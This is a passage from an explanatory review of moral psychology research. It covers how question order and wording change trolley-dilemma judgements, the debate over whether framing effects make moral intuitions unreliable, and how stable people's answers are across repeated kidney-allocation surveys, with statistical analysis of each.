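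If each dilemma has a correct answer, a person who recommends the sacrifice one week and opposes it the next was wrong at least once, but may have been right the other time. The 14% reversal rate in the retest data therefore shows only that at least 7% of the answers were wrong. The true share could be much higher, because people who gave the same answer twice may have been wrong both times.

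## How the order of presentation alters moral answers

Order effects cannot explain the week-to-week changes that Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found, but within a single session they can alter moral answers considerably.

Researchers can vary three kinds of order in a survey and test each separately: the sequence of scenarios, the positions of the options on the screen in a pairwise comparison, and the sequence of features within an option, such as whether a respondent reads about a patient's drinking before or after his age. If a researcher swaps the positions of two patients and changes nothing else, a respondent who picks the left-hand patient both times has chosen a different patient each time.

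Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2011), in *Order Effects in Moral Judgments*, mention research on legal decisions and children's moral reasoning in which the information presented first or last within a case affected the judgement. Their own experiments, like all the order experiments described below, vary the order of scenarios. They are therefore only indirect evidence about the effects of ordering options or features, which every pairwise comparison involves.

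Order effects are also distinct from wording effects, in which describing the same facts in different words changes people's answers. For example, people agree more readily with diverting a runaway trolley when the question is worded in terms of saving the five rather than killing the one. Philosophers often call both "framing effects", whereas psychologists and economists tend to use that term only for wording effects.

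### Diverting the trolley after pushing the man

The best-studied pair is the two trolley cases described earlier. In Switch, someone diverts the trolley, and in Push, someone pushes a man off a footbridge to stop it. When each case is shown alone, most people accept diverting the trolley and reject pushing the man.

Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, gave people sets of dilemmas in one order or its reverse. On a scale from −5 to +5, agreement with diverting the trolley averaged 2.9 when Switch came first and 1.5 when it followed two medical cases in which a healthy person dies so that five patients can live. Ratings of the medical cases hardly changed. Lanteri, Chelini and Rizzello later found that 94% of people accepted diverting the trolley when they saw Switch before Push, and 78% when they saw it after. Acceptance of pushing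 the man was 46% in one order and 48% in the other.

Wiegmann and colleagues inferred an asymmetry from results like these: an act that people normally accept loses support right after one they reject, but the rejected act gains no support from following an accepted one. They found part of this pattern by reanalysing the 1996 data one scenario at a time. Petrinovich and O'Neill had reported that order mattered when all the dilemmas were of a single kind but had no major effect in two other series. Because a pattern found by reanalysing old data needs a new test, Wiegmann and colleagues ran one.

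In each of their five cases, a railway employee called Karl can save three workers from a runaway train, but only by killing a stranger. He would push the stranger from a bridge in one case (Push), drop him through a trapdoor in another (Trap), and throw an ordinary switch in a third (Standard). The other two cases, Redirect and Run Over, fall between Trap and Standard. For a baseline, the researchers asked 100 students to rate one case each, from 1 (Karl should not act at all) to 6 (he absolutely should). Another 50 students rated all five, half starting with Standard and half with Push, and could not change earlier answers. The table shows the average ratings, with the percentage who disagreed with the act in brackets.

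| Case | Seen alone | From Standard down to Push | From Push up to Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 1.95 (80%) | 2.16 (76%) | 2.16 (80%) |
| Trap | 3.40 (40%) | 3.24 (52%) | 2.12 (80%) |
| Redirect | 4.15 (30%) | 3.84 (40%) | 2.52 (72%) |
| Run Over | 4.40 (10%) | 3.84 (32%) | 2.52 (72%) |
| Standard | 4.45 (15%) | 4.08 (32%) | 2.68 (68%) |

When Standard came first, 17 of 25 students agreed that Karl should throw the switch, and when it came last, 17 of 25 disagreed. Push had the same average rating in both orders. Of the 20 students who saw Push first and rejected it, 17 also rejected throwing the switch in Standard. Of the 17 who saw Standard first and accepted it, 11 went on to reject Push.

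Earlier experiments had lowered support for diverting the trolley without turning the average answer against it. Wiegmann and colleagues attribute their larger effect to the small steps between neighbouring cases, which gave respondents no obvious point at which to change their answer. However, they did not vary the size of the steps, and respondents who saw Standard last had read four other cases rather than one, which could also explain the larger effect. With 25 students in each order, the 36-point difference for Standard has a 95% confidence interval from about 10 to 62 points. The experiment is therefore good evidence that order matters in such a sequence, but it gives only a rough estimate of the size of the effect.

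### Trained philosophers

Some philosophers reply that such results show only how untrained people respond, and that experts would judge each case on its merits. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) tested this by giving pairs of cases to professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities. Besides trolley cases, they used pairs on moral luck, such as a drunk driver who hits a tree and one who hits a girl. Other pairs compared an act with an omission, such as snatching a drowning person's life vest and failing to offer him one.

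Researchers can measure the effect by counting the people who give both cases in a pair the same rating. When Push came before Switch, 73% of the philosophers rated the two alike, compared with 54% when Switch came first. The figures were 71% and 55% for other academics, and 68% and 53% for non-academics. Among those with a philosophy doctorate and a competence or specialisation in ethics, they were 75% and 50%. People who had just condemned pushing the man tended to judge the switch more harshly too, but people who had first approved of the switch usually still condemned the push.

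Order did not affect all the other pairs in the same way. *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* (Demaree-Cotton, 2014) tabulates the percentages. When the act came first, 38% of philosophers gave the same rating to taking the life vest and failing to offer one, compared with 25% when the omission came first. In a similar pair about oxygen, the difference was reversed, with 17% rating the two the same when the act came first and 29% when the omission did. In the two moral-luck pairs, order changed the percentage of all respondents who gave matching ratings by only 8 and 4 points.

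Schwitzgebel and Cushman also asked about general principles after the cases. The Doctrine of the Double Effect implies that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect, and many philosophers use it to explain why Push is worse than Switch. Of the philosophers who had seen the side-effect cases first, 62% endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who had first seen the cases of killing as a means. Both groups had read the same scenarios by then, so differences in information could not explain the gap.

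In *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), the same two researchers looked for conditions that would shrink the effect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone rated Switch and one other case on a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). The other case was either Push, in which the victim is a hiker wearing a heavy backpack, or Drop, in which a lever opens a trapdoor under him. In the table below, $d$ is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation of the ratings.

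| Case | Average when seen first | Average when seen second | Size of the order effect ($d$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 | 0.18 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 | 0.31 |
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 | 0.62 |

Ratings of Switch moved most, as before, but people also judged Push a little less harshly after Switch, so the asymmetry is one of degree. An experiment with 25 people in each order could easily miss a shift as small as the one in Push. Order again affected how many people rated both cases the same. For Push and Switch, 24% did so when Switch came first and 45% when it came second. For Drop and Switch, the figures were 46% and 70%.

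Philosophical training made no detectable difference to the order effect on ratings of any of the three cases, although the sample was large enough to detect even a small difference. In one analysis of how often people rated the pair alike, philosophers showed slightly smaller order effects, but this could easily have been chance ($p$ = 0.08).

Half the participants were told to reflect on arguments for and against and to consider other versions of the case, and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long over the first case as the other participants (a median of 98 seconds compared with 49) and treated the two cases alike less often (39% compared with 54%), but order affected them just as much.

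Schwitzgebel and Cushman also found that order effects were no smaller among the 77% of philosophers who knew the trolley problem and the Doctrine of the Double Effect, the 40% who said they had held a stable opinion on them before the experiment, or the 20% who claimed expertise. Among professors who specialised in ethics, 26% rated the two cases alike when Switch came first and 56% when it came second, a wider gap than among other philosophers. But the comparison included only 99 of these specialists, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman advise caution about the difference. They say their main result surprised them, and they still doubt that Judith Jarvis Thomson, who wrote some of the classic papers on the problem, would treat the cases as equivalent in one order but not the other.

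The effect on principles did not recur. In 2015, 59% of philosophers endorsed the Doctrine of the Double Effect when Switch had come first, and 62% when it had come second. This matters because order effects on ratings of single cases may not reflect people's final views. Someone who rates Switch before reading Push might reconsider Switch afterwards, and the survey would not record the change. Questions about principles come at the end, so they are a better test of whether order affects final views, and on those questions the two studies had different results. However, too few philosophers in the second study had faced conditions close to the original for a fair replication, and the result for that subgroup is compatible with the earlier 16-point gap.

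### Emotion, causal structure and consistency

One explanation of the asymmetry comes from the psychologist Joshua Greene's dual-process theory, which attributes the condemnation of Push to an automatic emotional reaction and the approval of Switch to a calculation of harms and benefits. On this account, the aversion carries over to the judgement of Switch when Push comes first, but the calculation does not prevent the aversion to Push when Switch comes first.

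Wiegmann and Michael Waldmann proposed a different account, based on the causal structure of the cases. The lever in Switch has two separate effects. It moves the trolley away from the five and sends it towards the one. Push has a single causal chain, in which the man's death stops the trolley. People who have just read Push focus on the link from an act to a death, so they give more weight to the similar link in Switch. People who have just read Switch focus instead on a link from an act to a rescue that does not pass through a death. Push has no such link, so their approval does not carry over.

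People may also want their answers to be consistent. Wiegmann and colleagues suggest that one way this could affect later answers is that prohibiting an act seems to require a reason, while permitting one usually does not. A respondent who rejects Push may tell herself that one must not kill an innocent person, a principle that would rule out Karl's act in all five cases. A respondent who approves of the switch may not have formed a principle to apply to the next case.

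To separate emotion from causal structure, Wiegmann and Waldmann devised a case in which the agent saves five people by pushing them off the tracks, and the train then kills someone further along. If order effects came from a lingering emotional reaction to pushing, judging either this case or Push first should change answers to the other. It did not, which is what the causal account predicts, because neither case's causal structure can be mapped onto the other's.

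Mihailov, Hannikainen and Wiegmann (2023), in *Sacrificing objects instead of persons*, looked for order effects when there was less emotion to carry over from one case to the next. They first repeated the standard experiment with 162 people, who again rated Switch less acceptable after Push ($d$ = 0.60), while ratings of Push did not change. When they replaced the push with a trapdoor, the gap between the ratings of the two cases still depended on order, but neither rating changed reliably on its own. They count this as evidence against the emotional explanation, but it is weak evidence. Dropping a man to his death may still arouse some emotion, and if emotion causes the order effect, less emotion should produce a smaller effect.

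Their next cases involved teacups. In one, a toy train is about to break five cups, and someone can divert it so that it breaks only one. In the other, the counterpart to Push, he has to throw one cup at a toy truck to save the rest. When 311 people judged whether he should do it, they found the diversion less acceptable if it came after the throw ($d$ = 0.45), and the throw more acceptable if it came after the diversion ($d$ = 0.27). Strong emotion can hardly explain this, since only teacups are at stake. But the causal account does not predict the increased support for the throw either, and Mihailov and colleagues describe the two-way effect as a puzzle that needs replication.

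The type of question also mattered. When 333 other people judged whether breaking the cup violated a household rule, order had no detectable effect. When the victims were human, people leaned towards saying that diverting the trolley broke the rule against killing if they had just read Push, though the result was marginal ($p$ = 0.053).

A wish to be consistent would explain most of these results if people adjust the opinions they hold less firmly. Most people reject Push outright, so their answers to it hardly change, while their opinions about teacups are weak enough to shift in both directions. It would also explain the small shift in Push among the academics. But none of these experiments tested this explanation directly, and it does not explain why answers to the oxygen and life-vest pairs moved in opposite directions. Which explanation is right matters in practice because a passing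 emotion should fade during a break between questions, whereas a wish to be consistent could last as long as respondents remember their earlier answers.

### From order effects to unreliability

The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong has used these findings to argue against moral intuitionism, the view that people can be justified in some moral beliefs without inferring them from anything else. He counts the effects of both order and wording as framing effects. His argument, as Demaree-Cotton sets it out, is roughly as follows.

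1. If people form moral intuitions in circumstances that make those intuitions unreliable, and ought to know it, the intuitions need support from other beliefs before they are justified.
2. Intuitions that are subject to framing effects are unreliable in those circumstances.
3. In many circumstances, moral intuitions are subject to framing effects.
4. People ought to know this.
5. In those circumstances, therefore, moral intuitions are not justified without such support.

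The argument that framing effects show moral answers to be unreliable depends on the assumption that the order of the questions doesn't affect whether diverting the trolley is wrong. If someone would call it wrong in one order and permissible in the other, at least one of those answers is false, and the argument holds even if we can't tell which.

Demaree-Cotton accepts the demand for reliability but argues that framing effects alone do not violate it, because a frame can influence answers on average and still leave nearly everyone's verdict unchanged. She thinks reliability depends on how likely a frame is to *determine* a belief, meaning that the person would have formed an inconsistent belief if the frame alone had been different. Sinnott-Armstrong therefore has to show both that frames influence answers and that this probability is high.

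Demaree-Cotton estimates the probability from published experiments. In one, by Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron, a man lies to a buyer about a defect in his car. When people first read that the buyer was a stranger and later that she was a friend, 88% rated the lie to the friend as worse. When the friend came first, 66% did. Demaree-Cotton concludes that order determined the answer for 22% of people and made no difference for the other 78%. Across the significant effects she collected, about 80% of answers on average would have stayed the same. Sinnott-Armstrong had cited a 45% probability of error as clearly too high, and Demaree-Cotton regards 80% reliability as probably good enough to justify a belief until evidence against it appears. She also expects framing to matter less outside the laboratory, where people have stronger opinions than they do about runaway trolleys.

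Three of the four lowest figures in her collection, between 60% and 68%, come from the experiment with Karl. She discounts them because the sample was small and the question after each case did not mention morality, although the initial instructions did.

McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, object to the way she arrives at her percentages. Each participant in most of these experiments saw only one frame, and a difference between two groups is not the probability that a given person's answer depends on the frame. Suppose that a share $p$ of people would say yes in one order and a share $q$ in the other. The share who would change their answer can then lie anywhere in the range

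$$|p-q|\;\le\;\text{share who change}\;\le\;\min(p+q,\;2-p-q)$$

For Nick's lie, the share of people whose answer changes with the order lies between 22% and 46%. It is 22% only if everyone who changes does so in the same direction. It could be as high as 46%, because if 34 of every hundred people changed from yes to no and 12 from no to yes, the results would still be 88% and 66%. For the philosophers in 2012, of whom 73% treated Push and Switch alike in one order and 54% in the other, the limits are 19% and 73%. Demaree-Cotton's average of 80% unchanged is therefore the highest value consistent with the data, not an estimate of the likely one.

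Researchers have to give the same people both versions to find out how many change their answers. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) did this for four types of framing effect in *Moral framing effects within subjects* and concluded that the results strengthen the case against the reliability of "some of our moral judgments". Sinnott-Armstrong also co-wrote the meta-analysis by McDonald and colleagues, so both studies come partly from one side of the dispute.

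In such designs, people who notice that two questions are equivalent may deliberately answer them alike, which hides the effect of the frame. Others would have changed their answers even if the frame had stayed the same, as some people did in the retest of six dilemmas. To attribute changes to the frame, a researcher needs to know how many answers change when she repeats the same frame.

Wiegmann and colleagues take a middle position. Before calling intuitions seriously flawed, they want evidence that the influence is morally irrelevant, that it moves people from one side to the other instead of merely weakening their agreement, and that it occurs where people ordinarily think about moral questions. Their results meet the first two conditions in four of the five cases. They are less sure of the third, because philosophers often discuss long series of similar cases but do not have to commit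 to a verdict on each before hearing the next.

### Wording and joint evaluation as comparisons

Wording effects have the most evidence behind them, so they are a useful comparison for the size of order effects. In a classic problem by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a disease threatens 600 people. Among respondents who read how many people would be saved, 72% preferred a programme that would certainly save 200 to a gamble with the same expected result. Among those who read how many would die, only 22% preferred the certain programme, though 400 deaths out of 600 is the same outcome as 200 people saved.

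McDonald and colleagues combined 109 articles on gain and loss wording in moral judgements, with 49,564 participants. In experiments where each person saw only one wording, the average effect was $d$ = 0.50. Studies that find an effect are more likely to be published, and after correcting for this bias, they estimated the effect at 0.22. If ratings follow a bell curve and the two groups' averages lie equally far on either side of the midpoint, an effect of 0.50 means that about 60% of one group and 40% of the other accept the act. With an effect of 0.22, the shares are about 54% and 46%.

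The order effects on Switch, 0.60 and 0.62, are larger than either figure and correspond to roughly 62% and 38%. The effect on Push among the academics, 0.18, is slightly smaller than the corrected average for wording. But these results come from single experiments on cases that researchers chose because earlier work had found order effects in them. A fair comparison would require pooling order experiments in a similar way and applying the same correction.

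Order and wording can also counteract each other. In the 2015 study, Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave participants disease-type problems. On the first such problem, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble when the options were worded as deaths and 32% when they were worded as lives saved. Non-philosophers were similar, at 83% and 43%. Participants then answered a second problem with the opposite wording, and their choices were closer to an even split. In a survey that includes both wordings, pooling the answers from both positions will therefore give a smaller wording effect than using the first answers alone.

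Comparing two cases side by side can affect moral answers more than reading them in sequence. Landy, Lemli and colleagues (2024), in *Moral preference reversals*, ran six studies with a total of 719 participants. They contrasted killing one person directly to save many with killing one person indirectly to save only a few. Participants judged the direct killing to be worse when they rated the acts separately, but the indirect killing to be worse when they considered both together. This reversal occurred whether the same people or different people made the two kinds of judgement. A likely reason is that the number of lives saved is hard to evaluate in isolation but easy to compare.

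Answers also depended on the type of task. In a matching task, respondents supply a value that would make two options equally good, instead of choosing between them or rating them. Landy and colleagues found that answers favoured direct killing to save many people more often in matching than in choice or rating. They conclude that people at least sometimes construct moral judgements on the spot, in response to the task.

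Presentation has a similar effect on medical priorities. In *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, 500 people across three studies judged pairs of treatments, one more effective and the other better for patients' quality of life. They gave more priority to effectiveness when they evaluated the two together than when they evaluated them one after the other. A kidney comparison always shows both patients together, so people may express different priorities there than they would if they rated each patient alone. Randomising the order cannot prevent this, because both patients are on the screen either way.

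People can sometimes correct these inconsistencies. *Fallible but improvable* (2026) compares what happens when people judge pairs of morally equivalent cases separately again, see them together, or see them together after being asked to assess their own consistency. It concludes overall that repeated evaluation reduces inconsistency. If so, an order effect found in people's first answers may overstate the effect that would remain after they reconsidered.

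### What a retest can detect

When researchers repeat a survey, they can give each person the scenarios in the original order or shuffle them again. Suppose a respondent always accepts diverting the trolley when she reads Switch first and always rejects it when she has just read Push. If she gets the same order in both sessions, she gives the same answer twice and appears perfectly stable. If the order is random in each session, her two answers will differ half the time.

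Most people are less extreme. Let $p_1$ be the chance that someone accepts the act when Switch comes first, and $p_2$ the chance when it comes after Push. Assume that both orders are equally likely and that nothing else links her answers. Her pair disagreement, the chance that two answers from different occasions differ, is then

$$D_{\text{fixed}} = p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)$$

if she keeps whichever order she received first, averaged over the two possible orders. If the researcher reshuffles for each session, it becomes

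$$D_{\text{reshuffled}} = D_{\text{fixed}} + \frac{(p_1-p_2)^2}{2}$$

With $p_1$ = 0.9 and $p_2$ = 0.6, pair disagreement is 33% with a fixed order and 37.5% with reshuffling, so the changes in order add 4.5 points. This increase grows with the square of the difference between $p_1$ and $p_2$, so order adds much instability only when its influence is strong.

Retest correlations are likewise higher when respondents keep the same order in both sessions than when the researcher randomly assigns orders again. In the academics' ratings of Switch, the two orders differed by one point on average, and an effect size of 0.62 implies a standard deviation of about 1.6. Suppose that half of a new sample receives each order, that order shifts everyone's ratings by the same amount, and that among people given the same order, ratings correlate at 0.60 between sessions. If every respondent keeps the same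 order, the correlation for the whole sample rises to 0.64, because the effect of order looks like a lasting difference between people. If the researcher randomly assigns orders again for the second session, the correlation falls to 0.55, even though the respondents are equally changeable in both designs.

Both designs are valid, but they measure different things. A fixed order measures how consistently people answer a particular questionnaire, including any effect of the order on their answers. Reshuffling measures how stable their answers to a scenario are when the questions around it change, which is closer to what a researcher needs to predict a choice in another context. However, reshuffling alone cannot show how much of the instability comes from order, because other causes of change are mixed in with it.

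Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong repeated their dilemmas in each person's original order, whereas participants in the repeated kidney surveys of 2024 and 2025 saw the comparisons in a reshuffled order. The kidney figures for instability therefore include any effect of the changed order, while the dilemma figures exclude it. The kidney answers could look less stable for this reason alone, even if both studies had used the same kind of question and the same interval, so comparing the two sets of figures directly would be misleading.

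The fixed-order retest suggests that order is not the main source of instability. Even when the order stayed the same, ratings of Gas reversed twice as often as ratings of Footbridge, the pushing case. Gas is the dilemma most like Switch, and that kind of case is also the most sensitive to order.

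## Stability in contested and uncontroversial cases

The gap between Gas and Footbridge is small compared with the one Boerstler and colleagues found in kidney allocation. They compared uncontroversial scenarios, in which nearly all respondents choose the same patient, with contested ones, which divide respondents. In the larger of their two studies, participants gave their usual answer about 99% of the time in uncontroversial scenarios and 86% to 88% of the time in contested ones.

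### Ten sessions in two weeks

The researchers recruited 30 people through Prolific for Study One and another 82 for Study Two. They asked participants to complete one session a day, five days a week, for two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs of fictional patients to judge, so anyone who finished all ten sessions gave 600 answers.

Study One described each patient by the decades of life a transplant would add, the number of child dependents, drinks per day before diagnosis, and past serious crimes. Study Two used years of life gained, elderly dependents, years on the waiting list, the hours the patient could work after the transplant, and weight, in six categories from underweight to very morbidly obese.

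Most of the pairs combined these features at random. Two pairs in each session were attention checks, which described one patient as losing years of life from the transplant. Six scenarios appeared in every session, once in Study One and twice in Study Two, so a participant could answer each of them up to ten or twenty times, respectively. The researchers designed three of the six to be uncontroversial and three to be contested. They randomised the patients' left-right positions and the order of the features so that participants would be less likely to recognise a scenario and repeat their earlier answer from memory.

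The researchers discarded every session in which a participant failed an attention check and excluded everyone who gave fewer than 300 answers. This left 19 of the 30 people in Study One and 52 of the 82 in Study Two. People who return to a survey day after day and pass its checks are probably more careful than most, so answers from an ordinary sample might be less stable.

The table shows the six repeated scenarios in Study Two, with patient A's value first in each pair. Scenarios marked U were designed to be uncontroversial, and those marked C to be contested. The last column gives the average response stability, with the standard deviation across participants in brackets.

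| Scenario | Years gained | Elderly dependents | Years waiting | Work hours | Weight | Answers for A | Response stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U1 | 20, 5 | 2, 0 | 5, 3 | 30, 40 | normal, overweight | 99.2% | 99.0% (3.8) |
| U2 | 20, 10 | 1, 0 | 5, 5 | 30, 0 | overweight, morbidly obese | 99.7% | 99.6% (1.7) |
| U3 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 | 1, 7 | 20, 30 | morbidly obese, normal | 0.5% | 99.4% (1.9) |
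| C1 | 25, 20 | 2, 1 | 5, 7 | 10, 30 | normal, overweight | 63.2% | 85.8% (14.1) |
| C2 | 10, 20 | 1, 0 | 5, 3 | 20, 40 | underweight, obese | 52.9% | 86.4% (14.4) |
| C3 | 5, 10 | 0, 2 | 7, 3 | 20, 30 | normal, obese | 71.9% | 87.9% (14.5) |

Stability varied much more between participants on the contested scenarios, ranging from 50% to 100%. Only 5 of the 52 participants gave the same answer every time on all six.

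In Study One, the scenarios designed to be uncontroversial had stabilities of 99.0%, 99.5% and 99.0%, and those designed to be contested had 95.3%, 93.9% and 89.7%. The gap was smaller than in Study Two but still statistically significant (*p* < 0.01). However, only the least stable scenario met the researchers' criterion for a contested scenario, which was less than 75% agreement.

Boerstler and colleagues define an uncontroversial scenario as one with more than 90% agreement in their introduction, but more than 75% in their methods section. The scenarios they designed to be uncontroversial all had over 99% agreement and meet both criteria, but the choice of criterion affects the classification of two scenarios in Study One that were meant to be contested and failed to be. If both count as uncontroversial, average stability in Study One is 97.3% for the five uncontroversial scenarios and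 89.7% for the one contested scenario. The gap remains, but it is weak evidence by itself because it rests on one contested scenario and 19 people.

Their abstract also differs from their tables. They write in the abstract that participants changed their answers to contested scenarios around 10% to 18% of the time across the two studies. In the tables, the rate is 5% to 10% in Study One and 12% to 14% in Study Two, and no scenario reaches 18%.

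### What response stability measures

Response stability is the share of a person's answers to a repeated two-option scenario that match their most common answer. Someone who chooses A eight times out of ten is 80% stable, and so is someone who chooses B eight times out of ten. Stability cannot fall below 50%, because one option must receive at least half of the answers.

Even a person with no preference usually scores above 50%. If she tosses a coin for each of ten answers, she will seldom get exactly five of each, and her response stability will average about 62%. The average is 59% with twenty answers and 75% with two, since two answers either match (100%) or differ (50%). A stability of 75% would therefore be a sign of some real preference in a long series of answers, but it is what coin-tossers would average in a survey given twice.

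The percentage can also make a person look more consistent than she is. Suppose that she answers eight to two, and a researcher compares two of her ten answers at random. There are 45 possible pairs, and 8 × 2 = 16 of them contain one A and one B. Her pair disagreement is 16/45, or 36%, so a researcher who had surveyed her on only two of those occasions would have seen a reversal more than a third of the time. For response stability $s$ over $n$ answers, pair disagreement is

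$$D = 2s(1-s)\,\frac{n}{n-1}$$

| Split of ten answers | Response stability | Pair disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 9 to 1 | 90% | 20% |
| 8 to 2 | 80% | 36% |
| 7 to 3 | 70% | 47% |
| 6 to 4 | 60% | 53% |
| 5 to 5 | 50% | 56% |

When a respondent's ten answers split evenly, pair disagreement is above 50% because, after the researcher draws one answer, five of the remaining nine are the opposite. Respondents who answer by coin toss average exactly 50% however many times they answer, so pair disagreement is better than response stability for comparing studies with different numbers of repetitions.

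A group's average stability is not enough to work out its average pair disagreement. If everyone were 86% stable, two answers by the same person would differ about 24% of the time in a long series. If 72% of people never changed and the other 28% split their answers evenly, average stability would still be 86%, but average pair disagreement would be only 14%. The standard deviation across participants supplies the missing information. With average stability $\bar s$ and standard deviation $\mathrm{SD}_s$, the group's pair disagreement is

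$$\bar D = 2\left[\bar s(1-\bar s)-\mathrm{SD}_s^2\right]\frac{n}{n-1}$$

If the researchers had surveyed these people only twice, about 21% would have reversed their answer to contested scenario C1, 20% to C2 and 18% to C3, compared with 1% to 2% for the uncontroversial scenarios. These estimates use the Study Two figures and assume twenty answers per person. The true values are slightly higher, because some participants gave fewer.

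A rough retest correlation is 1 minus the ratio of same-person disagreement to different-person disagreement. If a share $q$ of all answers favour A, two answers from different people differ with probability $2q(1-q)$, which is 50% for C2. The correlation is about 0.54 for C1, 0.59 for C2 and 0.56 for C3, not far below the 0.66 for dilemma ratings, although the format, interval and reshuffling all differ.

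For the uncontroversial scenarios, the same calculation gives a correlation of about zero because participants barely differed from one another. In U1, 0.8% of all answers favoured B, and the average participant departed from their usual choice 1.0% of the time, so most of the B answers must have come from people who usually chose A.

### Why answers change near the decision boundary

The Bradley-Terry model predicts less stability when two patients have similar priority scores. If the chance of choosing A is $p$, a person can give two different answers in two ways. She can choose A and then B, with probability $p(1-p)$, or B and then A, with the same probability. For a difference $d$ between the priority scores,

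$$D = 2p(1-p) = \frac{2}{2+e^{d}+e^{-d}}$$

| Difference in priority scores | Chance of choosing the favoured patient | Pair disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 39% |
| 2 | 88% | 21% |
| 4 | 98% | 4% |

In the earlier invented example, the respondent weighed 15 extra years of life for one patient against the other's child, and the difference was only 0.4. If asked that question twice, she would give conflicting answers 48% of the time. When every feature favoured the same patient, the difference was 3.2, and she would give conflicting answers about 8% of the time. Her weights are the same in both cases, so the stability of her answers can vary greatly between questions even when her priorities stay fixed.

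This derivation assumes that she considers the scenario from scratch each time. If she remembers an earlier answer and repeats it, she will disagree with herself less often. The formula also treats her weights as fixed, and any change in them would add disagreements.

*Experience and rationality under risk* reports a check from outside moral psychology, using choices about money. A step-by-step procedure brought each participant very close to indifference between two options, then repeated one of the last choices. Participants made the same choice 70.8% of the time. The 29% reversal rate is lower than the 50% that the model predicts at exact indifference, and corresponds to a score difference of about 1.5. Some participants may have remembered their first answer, and the procedure may have stopped slightly short of indifference. But reversals were much more common than the 1% to 2% in uncontroversial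 kidney scenarios.

The Bradley-Terry model gives the probability of each answer but doesn't explain what varies in the person's mind. Koriat and Adiv (2011) propose that people draw a small sample from a large pool of considerations each time they are asked, rather than retrieving a finished attitude. They give the answer that the sample favors. The next time, they draw a new sample, which may favor the other answer.

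Suppose a person samples seven considerations from a pool and follows the majority. If 80% of the pool favours A, she will choose A about 97% of the time, with a pair disagreement of 6%. If 60% does, she will choose A 71% of the time, with a pair disagreement of 41%. Here too, answers change most often in close cases, but the variation comes from which considerations happen to occur to her.

### Haste, complexity and closeness

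Boerstler and colleagues tested three explanations for the unstable answers, one of which was that participants had rushed. If so, leaving out the quick answers should have raised stability. In Study Two, stability instead fell slightly, from 93.1% for all answers to repeated scenarios to 92.8% for those that took at least six seconds and 92.1% for those that took at least nine. In Study One, it rose slightly, from 96.1% overall to 97.6% for answers that took at least nine seconds. The differences were not significant in either study. The comparison is not very sensitive, however, because the groups overlap, and every answer in the nine-second group is also in the other two.

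In the contested scenarios of Study Two, people seem to have hesitated rather than rushed when they departed from their usual choice. Answers that differed from a participant's usual choice took longer on average than answers that matched it in all three scenarios (11.4 seconds against 10.0 in C1, 13.7 against 9.1 in C2, and 12.4 against 9.1 in C3). Across participants, the relation between response time and stability was weak. In Study Two, participants who answered more slowly on average were slightly less stable (a correlation of −0.16, *p* = 0.05), and Study One showed no such relation.

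The uncontroversial scenarios are stronger evidence against carelessness. The same people answered them on the same screens and in the same sessions, and gave an unusual answer no more than 1% of the time. Slips should be about as common in C2 as in U2, so they cannot account for the rate of 12% to 14% in C2. In Study Two, participants also had to confirm every choice in a pop-up window, and they went back and changed their choice in fewer than 2% of trials. Careless reading is harder to rule out, because someone who skims the descriptions may notice the better patient in U2 and still miss something important in C2.

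The number of differing features evidently was not the main reason that contested scenarios were less stable. The contested scenarios in Study Two differed in all five features, and a person comparing that many at once might lose track of some. But U1 also differed in all five, and its stability was 99.0%. In Study One, scenarios with three differing features were on average less stable than those with four. Each study repeated only six scenarios, which is too few to rule out some effect of complexity.

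The features favour one patient more consistently in U1 than in the contested scenarios. Most people would probably count additional years of life, dependents, waiting time and ability to work in a patient's favour, and obesity against. If so, patient A in U1 has the better value on every feature except working hours. In C1, A would gain more years, has more dependents and is not overweight, but B has waited longer and could work 20 more hours. The participant has to decide how much each feature matters, and small differences in those weights can change the choice.

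The researchers tested this third explanation, closeness, by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to each participant's answers and using it to calculate her priority scores for both patients in every repeated scenario. In the contested scenarios of Study Two, participants whose scores for the two patients were further apart gave more stable answers, with a Spearman's rank correlation of 0.54 and an ordinary correlation of 0.43. The relation also held in a regression over all six scenarios that gave each participant her own baseline and slope.

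### Is the relation with closeness built in?

This association could arise partly from the method, because Boerstler and colleagues fitted the weights to all of a participant's answers, including those to the repeated scenarios, which made up a fifth of every session in Study Two. A participant who tossed a coin for every answer might, by luck, choose A fourteen times out of twenty in C1 and ten times out of twenty in C2. A model fitted to her answers would tend to find a larger score difference in C1 than in C2, to reproduce those counts. Closeness would then appear to predict her stability, although she has no priorities.

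The researchers reduced one source of this problem. A Bradley-Terry model gives larger weights to a person who answers consistently, and so larger score differences on everything. Before comparing participants, the researchers scaled each person's weights to the same overall length, which removes this effect. But the relative sizes of the weights still came from the same answers as the stability figures. The scaling also means we cannot look up the reported score differences in the table of pair disagreements, which is for unscaled scores.

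A better test is to fit the weights to one set of answers and measure stability in another. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) did this with over 400 participants in *Moral Change or Noise?*, using only the non-repeated scenarios to estimate the weights. Closer cases were still less stable (a regression coefficient of −0.043 for each unit of closeness), and a model cannot produce this result just by reproducing the repeated answers. If the weights are not rescaled, however, the coefficient may partly reflect differences between people rather than between cases, because a generally erratic person will have small weights and seem to find every case close.

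The regression by Boerstler and colleagues also shows that the fitted scores locate a person's decision boundary only imprecisely. For a participant whose priority scores were equal, the regression predicted a stability of 86%. The fitted model implies that she would choose at random, which would give about 59% over twenty answers. Part of the discrepancy may come from fitting a straight line to a curved relation. Errors in the estimated scores would also contribute, because some apparent ties would not be real. A participant who follows a strict rule instead of weighing features could also be certain about a case that the fitted model places on her boundary.

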